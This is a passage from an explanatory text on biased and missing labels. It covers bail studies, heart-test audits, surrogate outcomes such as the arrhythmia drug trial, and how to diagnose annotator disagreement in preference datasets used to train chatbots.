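1. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants.
2. Take the people that judge released, so that every outcome is on record.
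3. Rank them by the model's prediction of their risk.
4. Treat the riskiest as detained, one after another, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
5. Count the bad outcomes among those who remain, and compare them with the stricter judge's.

Suppose a lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 120 miss court. A stricter judge hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 800, of whom 100 miss court. The analyst removes the 100 people the model ranks as riskiest from the lenient judge's 900. If 45 of them missed court, 75 absences remain among the 800 still released. The model's ranking would then have prevented 25 more absences than the stricter judge did, with the same number of people in jail.

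Contraction doesn't require analysts to guess what a detained person would have done if released, but it can test only release rates at or below that of the most lenient judge. It also measures the combined performance of the model and that judge, because everyone the judge detained stays detained. If the judge is unusually good at identifying people who will abscond, some of the model's apparent performance is due to the judge.

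Analysts can also use differences among judges to estimate how often defendants would miss court if all of them were released. Suppose that 14% of released defendants miss court under judges who release 70% of defendants, 16% under judges who release 80%, and 18% under judges who release 90%. Extending the line through these points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 20%. The estimate depends on the line staying straight between 90% and 100%, where there are no data.

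Judges may differ in more than leniency. *Multi-Margin Selection in Leniency Designs* points out that one judge may give most weight to the charge and another to the defendant's record, so two judges with the same release rate may release different people. Judges may also differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* discusses research on radiologists in which those who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more real cases. If the radiologists had differed only in how readily they diagnosed pneumonia, those with more wrong diagnoses would have missed fewer cases. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a stricter judge detained everyone a more lenient one did, plus some others. Contraction can still compare the total number of bad outcomes under the model's ranking with the number under the stricter judge.

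### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. Under New York law, judges at bail hearings are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will return to court, so the researchers used missed court dates as the label. They trained a model on released defendants, then used it to predict the risk for both released and detained defendants.

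Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. This alone does not show that the judges misjudged the risk. They may have known the risk and released these defendants anyway because they were reluctant to jail anyone.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared judges who heard similar cases in the same courthouse, on the same day of the week and in the same month. They divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had simply set a lower limit on risk, all its additional detainees could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only about a third did, and the rest came from lower in the model's ranking, while riskier people were released.

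Contraction then showed how much this mattered:

| Change from the most lenient group | Extra defendants in jail, percentage points | Reduction in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| What the second group of judges did | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| Model's ranking, same number in jail | 6.6 | 20.1% |
| Model's ranking, same reduction | 2.8 | 9.9% |

To check whether the most lenient judges were unusually good at detaining people with hidden risks, the researchers trained another model only on people those judges had released and used it to predict the outcomes of people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had this skill, the model would have predicted too few absences among the stricter judges' defendants. Its predictions were about right on average.

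These comparisons only involved detaining more people. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated letting the model's ranking decide every case, which meant releasing some people the judges had detained. They filled in their missing outcomes using those of released defendants with similar records. The model's ranking could cut missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4% with no increase in missed court dates.

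Filling in outcomes this way can make a model look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who see gang tattoos that the records don't mention. If the judges detain every young defendant with such a tattoo, none of the young defendants they release will have one. A model built on the assumption that the detained would have behaved like those released will underestimate the danger of releasing them.

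The researchers therefore tested a worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges would have detained was certain to miss court if released. The model's ranking still achieved 58.3% of the original reduction in missed court dates, or about 14% fewer than under the judges. Much of the reduction remained because most of it came from detaining high-risk people whom the judges had released, and their outcomes were on record.

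Sometimes there are no similar cases with known outcomes. If judges detain everyone with a certain kind of record, the data contain no released defendant of that kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains that the usual corrections for a skewed sample often fail on selective labels, even if the decision-makers had no private information. It proposes using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing labels. This helps if the experts are right, but if they share a mistake, the labels will repeat it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a model to predict the missing labels in settings such as hiring and lending, and estimates how much bias the predictions add to measures of fairness.

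### Aims the label omits

Even a complete record of missed court dates might not cover everything judges care about, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. A judge who detains someone who is unlikely to miss court may be worried about violence, so a model that predicts absences better than the judge might do worse at the judge's actual aim.

The researchers tested this by measuring other outcomes. With the same number of people in jail, the ranking designed to reduce missed court dates also cut new arrests by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. Training the model on those serious crimes instead cut those arrests by 57.3%. Missed court dates were therefore a usable proxy for dangerousness but a much worse label than arrests for violence, at least if such arrests are a good guide to violent crime.

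Race was the other main concern. At the judges' release rate, people from minority groups would make up 90.1% of those jailed under the model's ranking, compared with 88.9% of those the judges jailed. Other versions of the ranking reduced both missed court dates and the racial disparity.

This approach can only check aims that somebody has measured. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law gives judges a narrow task, and they warn against treating sentencing the same way. Besides the risk of reoffending, a sentence may reflect retribution, deterrence and the offender's remorse, which the data don't record. Even if a model predicted reoffending better than a judge, that would not show that the judge's sentences were wrong.

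The New York results look more favourable to algorithms than the Wisconsin results do, but the two studies tested different things. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a complex model on hundreds of thousands of New York cases and compared it with judges at equal release rates. The Wisconsin tool used a simple formula, and its recommendations were stricter than the judge's decisions. The New York study also assumed that judges would follow the model's ranking, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that only an experiment could show what judges would do with it.

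### Heart tests and the patients who never had one

Doctors in emergency departments face a similar decision when a patient might be having a heart attack. The first tests are easy to run but inconclusive. A stress test or a catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart, gives a clearer answer. In his slides for a 2021 talk, *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, Mullainathan puts the death rate from a recent heart attack at 10–20% and says that treatment roughly halves it. His model's label is a positive result on either of the two clearer tests, so only patients who had one of those tests have a label.

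Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used such a model to look for mistakes in testing. They could check one kind of mistake directly, because when doctors tested patients with low predicted risk, the results showed whether the tests had been worthwhile. They found that many of these tests were not.

Patients with high predicted risk whom doctors didn't test were harder to judge, because a doctor may have seen something reassuring that never entered the records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at these patients' later health, which does not depend on anyone ordering a heart test. If the doctors had been right not to test them, these patients should have done well, but many later suffered serious harm, including death. Doctors were therefore testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones.

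Later deaths are also an imperfect measure of whether a patient needed the test, because a frail patient might have died of something that no heart test would have found. The researchers therefore compared hospital shifts, some of which tested more patients than others. If similar patients arrive on each shift, a patient's chance of being tested depends partly on which shift they happen to arrive on, and any difference in health between the shifts' patients reflects the extra testing. The comparison confirmed both the over-testing and the under-testing, but it would be misleading if the shifts that tested more also gave better care in other ways.

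According to the study, doctors appear to make these mistakes because they use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. This suggests that more testing alone would not help. A hospital that only rewarded doctors for ordering fewer tests might also cut useful ones.

### Correcting for missing outcomes and wrong labels together

The studies of bail and heart tests mostly treat a recorded outcome as correct. But a label can be wrong as well as recorded for only some people, and the decision can change how wrong it is. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the cost label from the hospital audit by Obermeyer's team in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, treating high cost as a yes-or-no label for high medical need.

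| Patients | Low need but high cost | High need but low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the care programme | 37% | 39% |
| In the care programme | 64% | 13% |

Each percentage is a share of the patients with that level of need. The authors suggest that patients in the programme got closer supervision, which raised their costs whatever their health. In a group where half the patients have high need, 49% would get the high-cost label outside the programme and 76% inside it. A model that left out enrolment would mix the effects of illness with those of the programme.

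The correction works like the earlier one for randomly flipped labels, except that the two kinds of error can have different rates. Let α be the share of true negatives that the label records as positive, and β the share of true positives that it records as negative. For patients with given features under a given decision,

true rate = (recorded rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

For the patients in the programme, the estimate is (0.755 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64 − 0.13) = 0.5, which is the true share with high need. Because the divisor is only 0.23, an error of one percentage point in the recorded rate becomes an error of more than four points in the estimate.

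Guerdan and colleagues build this correction into the model's training, with separate error rates for each decision. They also reweight the cases so that the patients who received a given decision resemble the whole population. If doctors enrolled half of the older patients but only a tenth of the younger ones, each enrolled younger patient would count five times as much as each enrolled older one.

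To work out α and β for a decision, an analyst needs two pieces of outside information. One option is a group of cases known to be free of the condition, such as patients with a negative result on a highly accurate test. Any positive labels among them are false, so they reveal α. Cases known to have the condition reveal β in the same way. The third option is a trusted estimate of how common the condition is. For example, if α is 10%, the true rate is 30% and the recorded rate is 28%, then

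0.28 = (1 − β) × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70

and β must be 30%. Any two of the three will do, but the analyst needs them for each decision. Knowing the true rate among untreated patients does not reveal the error rates among treated ones.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true outcomes. The table shows the percentage of cases that each model classified correctly. A model trained on the true outcomes got about 77% right in every row.

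| False positives, false negatives | No correction | Accounts for decisions only | Full correction, known error rates | Full correction, estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 40% | 54.2 | 51.4 | 73.7 | 69.1 |
| 20%, 20% | 54.9 | 75.1 | 72.5 | 66.6 |
| 40%, 0% | 46.8 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 64.6 |

The full correction does well in all three rows when the error rates are known, but 5 to 10 percentage points worse when they have to be estimated. In the middle row, the model that ignores label errors does best, because equal error rates in both directions leave most yes-or-no predictions unchanged. The correction is therefore most useful when the error rates differ between the two directions and have been measured well.

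The method also relies on the strong assumptions that there is no confounding, such as frailty that a doctor notices but nobody records, and that error rates are the same for everyone who received the same decision. In the hospital audit, though, Black patients cost less than white patients who were equally ill. The basic version of the correction would miss that difference, although according to the paper it can be combined with methods that let error rates vary between groups.

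### Outcomes that come too late

Some outcomes are recorded for everyone, but only after years. Researchers then often use a surrogate outcome, an early or easily measured outcome that stands in for the later one. A drug trial might measure blood pressure instead of strokes, and a job-training scheme might count how many participants have jobs after one year instead of ten.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed how badly relying on a surrogate outcome can go wrong. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were known to have a higher risk of sudden death, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those heartbeats. The trial tested whether the drugs also saved lives. Each patient first tried a drug, and the researchers randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo only if it had suppressed their irregular heartbeats. The surrogate outcome had therefore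 improved in everyone they compared before the comparison began.

Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. The average follow-up was ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
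| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The drugs affected the surrogate as doctors expected, but about 8.3% of the patients taking them died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo.

A surrogate can correlate with the target and respond to treatment, yet still give the wrong direction for the treatment's effect on the target. In an invented example of this, each group has 1,000 patients.

| Group | Frequent irregular heartbeats | Deaths among them | Few irregular heartbeats | Deaths among them | All deaths |
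|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 500 | 50 (10%) | 500 | 20 (4%) | 70 |
| Drug | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 90 (10%) | 110 |

In both groups, patients with few irregular heartbeats are less likely to die, and the drug moves 400 patients into that category. An analyst who applied the death rates from the first row to the patients in the second would predict 10 + 36 = 46 deaths, but the real number is 110.

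The prediction is wrong for two reasons. First, irregular heartbeats may be a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death. Suppressing them would then leave the 400 patients as likely to die as before, and 70 would still die. Second, the drug causes the other 40 deaths by doing harm in another way, which the count of irregular heartbeats does not measure.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates in 1989 that rules out both problems. A treatment should affect the surrogate, and the surrogate should help predict the final outcome. But the crucial condition is that, once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment gives no further information about the final outcome:

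P(final outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(final outcome | surrogate)

The invented drug fails this test. Among patients with few irregular heartbeats, 4% die without the drug and 10% die with it.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, apply a similar condition to groups of people. They distinguish proxies that the target causes, such as medical spending when the target is illness, from surrogates that come before the target and help cause it. They call a surrogate unbiased only if people with the same value of it have the same chance of the final outcome whichever group they belong to. A surrogate could therefore work well on average but mislead about one group if something else affects that group's later outcomes.

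Prentice's condition is hard to use because checking it requires the final outcomes of treated patients, which the surrogate was meant to replace. Data from an earlier drug can help, but a new drug may cause harm in a different way. Chatbot advice presents the same difficulty because users rate it immediately but can judge it properly only in hindsight.

### Combining several early outcomes

A single early measure is unlikely to capture everything a treatment does. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combine several. Their method uses two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and what happened to them soon afterwards. The second records early and final outcomes for other people, and need not say who received the treatment. The analyst then takes three steps:

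1. Use the second dataset to train a model that predicts the final outcome from the early ones.
2. Apply it to everyone in the experiment. Each person's prediction is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

The result is an estimate of the treatment's long-term effect. Suppose that, in the second dataset, people who have a job after a year work for an average of six of the next ten years, while the rest average three. If a training scheme raises employment after a year from 40% to 50%, the average index rises from 4.2 to 4.5 years, an estimated effect of 0.3 years of extra work per person.

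The researchers tried the method on a California job-training experiment that had followed people for nine years. Using only employment in the first year and a half, they could have estimated the effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of a direct comparison of long-term outcomes.

The method works only if Prentice's crucial condition holds for the early outcomes taken together and the link between early and final outcomes is the same in both datasets. The link could differ if, for instance, the training scheme placed people in temporary jobs that ended after a year. Their early employment would look as good as anyone else's, and the index would overstate the benefit.

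Adding early measures makes the first condition more plausible, as long as they cover the ways the treatment could do harm. For the heart drugs, an index combining irregular heartbeats, blood pressure and exercise tests could still have missed the danger. If nobody in the second dataset had taken the drugs, the model could not have predicted the extra deaths unless the drugs' harm showed up in one of those early measures.

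## Reading disagreement among annotators

The audits described so far compared labels with outside evidence, such as a blood test or a missed court date. Many preference labels can't be checked this way because nobody records whether a chatbot's advice turned out well. A developer can still ask a second annotator to judge the same answers, or the first annotator to judge them again a month later. If the two judgements differ, there are at least five possible causes.

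| Cause | Example | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Hard item | A question has two sensible meanings | Annotators split on this item but agree on most others |
| Careless work | Someone clicks without reading | One person's labels match neither other people's nor their own earlier ones |
| Different readings of the instruction | "Helpful" means informative to one annotator and comforting to another | Each person is consistent, but they disagree about certain kinds of answer |
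| Different values | Annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should give political opinions | Each person is consistent, and clearer instructions do not bring them together |
| No settled opinion | Someone has to score a routine greeting out of 100 | One person gives different scores on different days |

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) proposes a similar scheme, which sorts the causes of disagreement into data, task and annotators and separates systematic from random variation. These causes can combine. For example, an ambiguous sentence may divide annotators by background, so that disagreement caused by the ambiguity looks like a difference in values.

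### Agreement and validity

The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Each picks the left-hand answer half the time, and they agree on 80 pairs. Two people choosing at random would both pick left on about 25 pairs and both pick right on another 25, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

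Suppose both annotators always choose the longer answer, which appears on the left in half of the pairs. They agree on all 100 pairs, so kappa is 1. If length is unrelated to quality, half their labels are wrong.

Kappa measures reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements agree. It does not measure validity, which is whether they capture the intended quantity. Random errors lower kappa, but a labeling habit that annotators share raises it, so a developer who keeps only the annotators who agree most with their colleagues may increase the habit's effect on the labels.

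Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found high agreement on a question whose answer scale did not work. Nine language models rated social media comments by answering ten questions, most with five possible answers. On the question about violence, the models' agreement was 0.758 by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles many raters and graded answers. On a working scale, each higher answer should require a more hateful comment than the one below it, but the models' answers to this question did not follow that order.

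Low agreement is also hard to interpret. If 60% of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, the group may be divided, with 60% always preferring the blunt answer and 40% always preferring the gentle one. It may instead be undecided, with each person picking the blunt answer 60% of the time.

| Group | Labels for the blunt answer | Two annotators agree | One annotator repeats the same choice |
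|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| Undecided | 60% | 52% | 52% |

The 52% comes from 0.6² + 0.4². Asking the same annotators again would help tell the groups apart, but adding new annotators would not, because the first two columns of figures would stay the same.

### Separating items, people and occasions

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research to annotation. For annotator i, item j and occasion t,

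label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ is the true label, β is error due to the item, ρ is the annotator's lasting tendency, and σ is situational error, which varies between occasions. When the label is a category, their sum determines the probability of a correct label.

The paper illustrates the three kinds of error with invented fact-checking tasks. An ambiguous claim that a study "proves" coffee cures depression misleads an annotator each time it appears. An annotator without medical knowledge repeatedly rejects a true claim about vitamin D, while a colleague gets it right. Another annotator, tired or distracted, once marks as false the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, despite knowing it is true.

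Depending on the kind of error, developers can rewrite guidelines for confusing items, train or screen annotators, or shorten sessions to reduce tiredness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that most research on annotators has studied lasting characteristics such as background, and calls for more attention to how their judgement changes as they work. Tiredness causes roughly random error if items arrive in random order, but it causes systematic error on medical questions if they all come at the end of a shift.

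So far the model assumes that each item has one true label. Chew and colleagues also allow each annotator to have their own:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

where δ is a stable difference in how one person interprets one item. For example, one annotator may find "You're being ridiculous" offensive every time, while another never does. If the task is to record personal reactions, neither has made a mistake.

Chew and colleagues propose asking annotators to judge one another's labels to find out whether a dataset has one shared truth or individual truths. They then estimate how much the chance of approval varies with the item, the labeller, the judge and the pairing of labeller and judge. If there is one shared truth, most variation should come from items that confuse everyone. Labellers and pairings should matter much more than items if there are individual truths, because some people would regularly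 accept each other's reasoning and reject other people's.

They tried this on VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written them.

| Source of variation in approval | Variance |
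|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pairing of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better, but the result is mixed by their own criterion. Items account for four times as much variation as pairings, and labellers for almost none. The judges differed most, but a judge who rejects more labels may simply expect better explanations. Estimates of how much people vary are also unreliable with only four people.

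Two further analyses of the same data give more support to the idea of individual truths. When the researchers counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error that unambiguous items had. This follows partly from their definition of an ambiguous item as one for which annotators had accepted more than one label. But when they counted a label as an error only if the annotator who chose it later rejected it, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items, and annotators who had chosen one of several defensible readings usually stood by it.

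The data provide little evidence about situational error because the study got its repeated measurements by scoring each label in two ways. A direct test would have had annotators label the same sentences twice.

### Asking the same person again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, whose paper on preference labels appeared earlier, draw on two ideas from opinion research, which has long used repeated questions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were hardly related. Such answers are called non-attitudes, because the person has no opinion for the question to measure. The psychologist Paul Slovic later described constructed preferences, which people form when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, a treatment with a "90% survival rate" can attract more people than one with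 a "10% mortality rate", although the two are the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for preference data.

| Check | What the analyst changes | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The date, with the same prompt and answer | A non-attitude |
| Framing | The wording, with the same meaning | A constructed preference |
| Order | Which of two answers comes first | A shortcut, such as picking the first |
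| Cross-item | The item, with the same underlying value at stake | No coherent position on that value |

They applied the checks, except the order check, to two datasets. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers by about 1,500 people in 75 countries. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts included many borderline cases, chosen to provoke disagreement.

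Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

The paper also reports the median of the annotators' individual inconsistency rates, which is 56.4% for PRISM and 36.7% for PluriHarms. The overall rate can differ from the median because it gives more weight to people with many pairs. Suppose one annotator has 90 pairs, 9 of them inconsistent, and two others each have 5 pairs, 3 of them inconsistent. The overall rate is 15%, but the median annotator's rate is 60%. In PluriHarms, nearly everyone rated the same seven pairs of prompts, so the two figures are close.

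The gap in PRISM probably has another cause. An appendix describes a much larger pool of 43,933 similar pairs, 54.9% of which were inconsistent. The median of 56.4% fits that pool far better than it fits the 683 pairs, so it should not be compared with the 19.9%.

Both overall rates also include gaps that may be reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers, and different answers can deserve different scores. In four of the seven PluriHarms pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. About 106 of the 240 gaps were in the direction they expected. Excluding those 106 gaps lowers the rate to about 20%.

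The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. They sorted them by hand, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Largely because of that question, they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other routine exchanges as non-attitudes, although a careless click on a greeting would look the same. The 44 cases also can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes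 are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

Analysts can use PluriHarms to test the effect of framing, because three of its pairs word much the same request in different ways. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. Two of the pairs show why an analyst should look at averages as well as individual gaps.

| Pair | Gaps over 30 points | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording |
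|---|---|---|---|
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individuals were about equally inconsistent on both pairs. On the first pair, the differences in their scores nearly cancelled out, as random errors do. On the second, the change in wording systematically lowered scores, by 15 points on average, though one could argue that the reactor prompts differ slightly in meaning.

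### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

To measure each annotator's consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and compared how much the annotator's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of prompts. Annotators with below-median variation gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the less consistent half would therefore reduce noise but also make the average judgement stricter.

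They then simulated panels of five annotators who decide by majority whether a prompt is harmful. They report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to combine both sets of changes, but only the first set results from removing inconsistent annotators.

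The consistent half also may not have given better labels. A theme such as self-harm contains both mild and alarming prompts. An annotator who reads them carefully and scores them differently would look inconsistent by this measure, while one who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 would look perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or reweighting annotators produces a better reward model, and they call that an open question.

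The results also depend on how similar two items must be to count as a pair. The researchers required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM but only 0.7 in PluriHarms, where a threshold of 0.8 would have left no pairs.

Most widely used preference datasets don't allow these checks, because they rarely include two judgements of the same answer by the same person. Adding repeats to new data is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. For 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. Testing different wordings costs more, because somebody has to write versions that mean the same thing.

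### Consistent annotators who mean different things

Asking annotators to label the same answers twice cannot reveal that one of them consistently applies a different meaning of "helpful". For example, two annotators could judge equal numbers of two kinds of answer and each give exactly the same labels a month later, even though they understand "helpful" differently.

| Kind of answer | Annotator 1 calls it helpful | Annotator 2 calls it helpful |
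|---|---|---|
| Informative but cold | 80% | 40% |
| Comforting but vague | 40% | 80% |

Both pass the repeat check and call 60% of answers helpful overall. The difference appears only when the analyst looks at the two kinds of answer separately.

Analysts can look for this pattern with differential item functioning, a method from educational testing that checks whether people with the same overall ability perform differently on a particular question. A maths problem about cricket, for example, may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for equally able pupils who have. With annotators, the method checks whether someone is stricter or more lenient on certain items than their overall strictness would predict.

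*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) set up a model that makes such comparisons possible. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, and for each step up the scale of answers,

log(probability of the higher answer / probability of the lower one) = θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard the question is to agree with, α is the annotator's severity and τ is the difficulty of that step. A severe annotator needs a more hateful comment before giving a higher answer. To check for uneven treatment, the analyst subtracts a further term, β, for one annotator's ratings of comments about one group. If β is zero, the annotator treats that group's comments like any others. If it is 0.5, the odds of the higher answer are e^(−0.5), or 0.61, times what the annotator's general severity would predict.

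Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues found in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022) that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial group. This doesn't show who was right, because people in the targeted group may be more easily offended or may recognise insults that others miss.

Sachdeva and Boudol compared language models with human annotators in the same way. Given their general severity, the models were more likely than expected to label a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to label it as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. In the largest disagreements, the models seemed to interpret the questions about extreme speech more literally than people did. Reversing the order of the questions nearly halved one model's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers.

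This kind of analysis compares annotators with one another, so it can't detect a misreading they all share. The analyst also has to decide which kinds of item to compare. Regressing preferences on many features of the answers, which the next section covers, can suggest which kinds to choose.

Sometimes annotators score several criteria and also give an overall rating. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, use such data to estimate how a group of evaluators combines criterion scores into an overall rating. They assume only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. An analyst can then flag ratings far from what the group would have given for the same criterion scores. Kitch and Shah tried this on reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference, where reviewers scored contribution, soundness and presentation. In a simplified model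 of the conference, nearly 16% of decisions would have changed if every reviewer had weighed the criteria as the group did. The same approach could show that one annotator's "helpful" rating depends mostly on accuracy and another's on warmth.

### Interviews and changed instructions

Statistics can show that two annotators differ on certain items, but finding out why often requires talking to them. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored the answers on eight five-point scales. Even so, differences between the answers accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in scores, depending on the scale.

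Agreement was worst on the scale for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In an interview, the first psychiatrist explained that an answer earned a high score only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The second thought an answer only had to suggest professional help and avoid claiming to be therapy. Without the interview, an analyst might suspect carelessness, and a repeat check couldn't rule it out, because anyone who almost always gives a 2 would pass.

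Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that better measurement cannot resolve. That may be true of some of the disagreement, but a single score also combined a factual question with a question of values. Judging from the interviews, a separate yes-or-no question about whether the answer mentions being an AI would probably have produced near-perfect agreement. The psychiatrists could then have disagreed openly about how much such a reminder matters.

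An experiment can show whether the instructions affect the labels. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues tested this with tweets in African American English, a dialect whose ordinary expressions can sound rude to people who don't speak it. They told some annotators each tweet's likely dialect, asked others to consider the author's likely race, and gave a third group neither prompt. Annotators who were told the likely dialect were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive.

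The tweets were the same for every group, so the extra information must have changed the labels. This suggests that some of the original labels reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect. Annotators who were all unfamiliar with it could have agreed with one another, and a kappa calculated from their labels would not have revealed the problem. The new labels weren't necessarily all correct either, because some annotators may have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced. Labels from speakers of the dialect could serve as a reference.

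Better instructions will not remove every disagreement among annotators. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that people's identities and beliefs also affect which language they consider toxic.

### Disagreement as something to model

Many researchers argue that developers should preserve disagreements among annotators. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that people can disagree about an answer and all have valid reasons, and that combining their labels determines which views the model can learn. Developers can train a model to predict the spread of opinions or a particular person's answer instead of the majority's choice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites research in which models that kept individual annotators' views did better on subjective tasks than models trained on majority votes.

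Li, Mire and colleagues also found that safety models predicted people's harm ratings better when the researchers adapted them to individual annotators. This is evidence that annotators differ in stable ways, because purely random differences would be unpredictable. But the differences may not all be about values. If one person scores everything 20 points higher than another, a personalised model can learn that gap without learning what either person considers harmful.

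Annotators' demographic groups are a poor guide to their individual ratings. In the same study, features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. A developer who modelled only the average view of each age group or political party would miss most of the disagreement.

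Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check that responses express preferences at all before modelling different values. The check matters in the earlier example of blunt and gentle answers, where an ordinary reward model learns the same score gap, log(0.6/0.4) or 0.41, from the divided group and the undecided one. Training a chatbot on that score makes blunt answers more common in both cases. This overrides no firm preference in the undecided group, but in the divided group the chatbot increasingly gives 40% of people an answer they consistently dislike, although it could have learnt to give different people different answers.

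Annotators can disagree consistently and still be wrong. An annotator who always marks down an unfamiliar dialect will pass every repeat check, and a personalised model will reproduce that judgement accurately. Whether to preserve it depends on the target. The label may be correct if the developer wants to predict how that particular reader will react, but it is wrong if the target is whether the writer meant to insult someone.

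## Finding out what a preference dataset rewards

Even when a dataset has only one label for each pair of answers, an analyst can look across thousands of pairs for what the chosen answers have in common, such as greater length or more agreement with the user.

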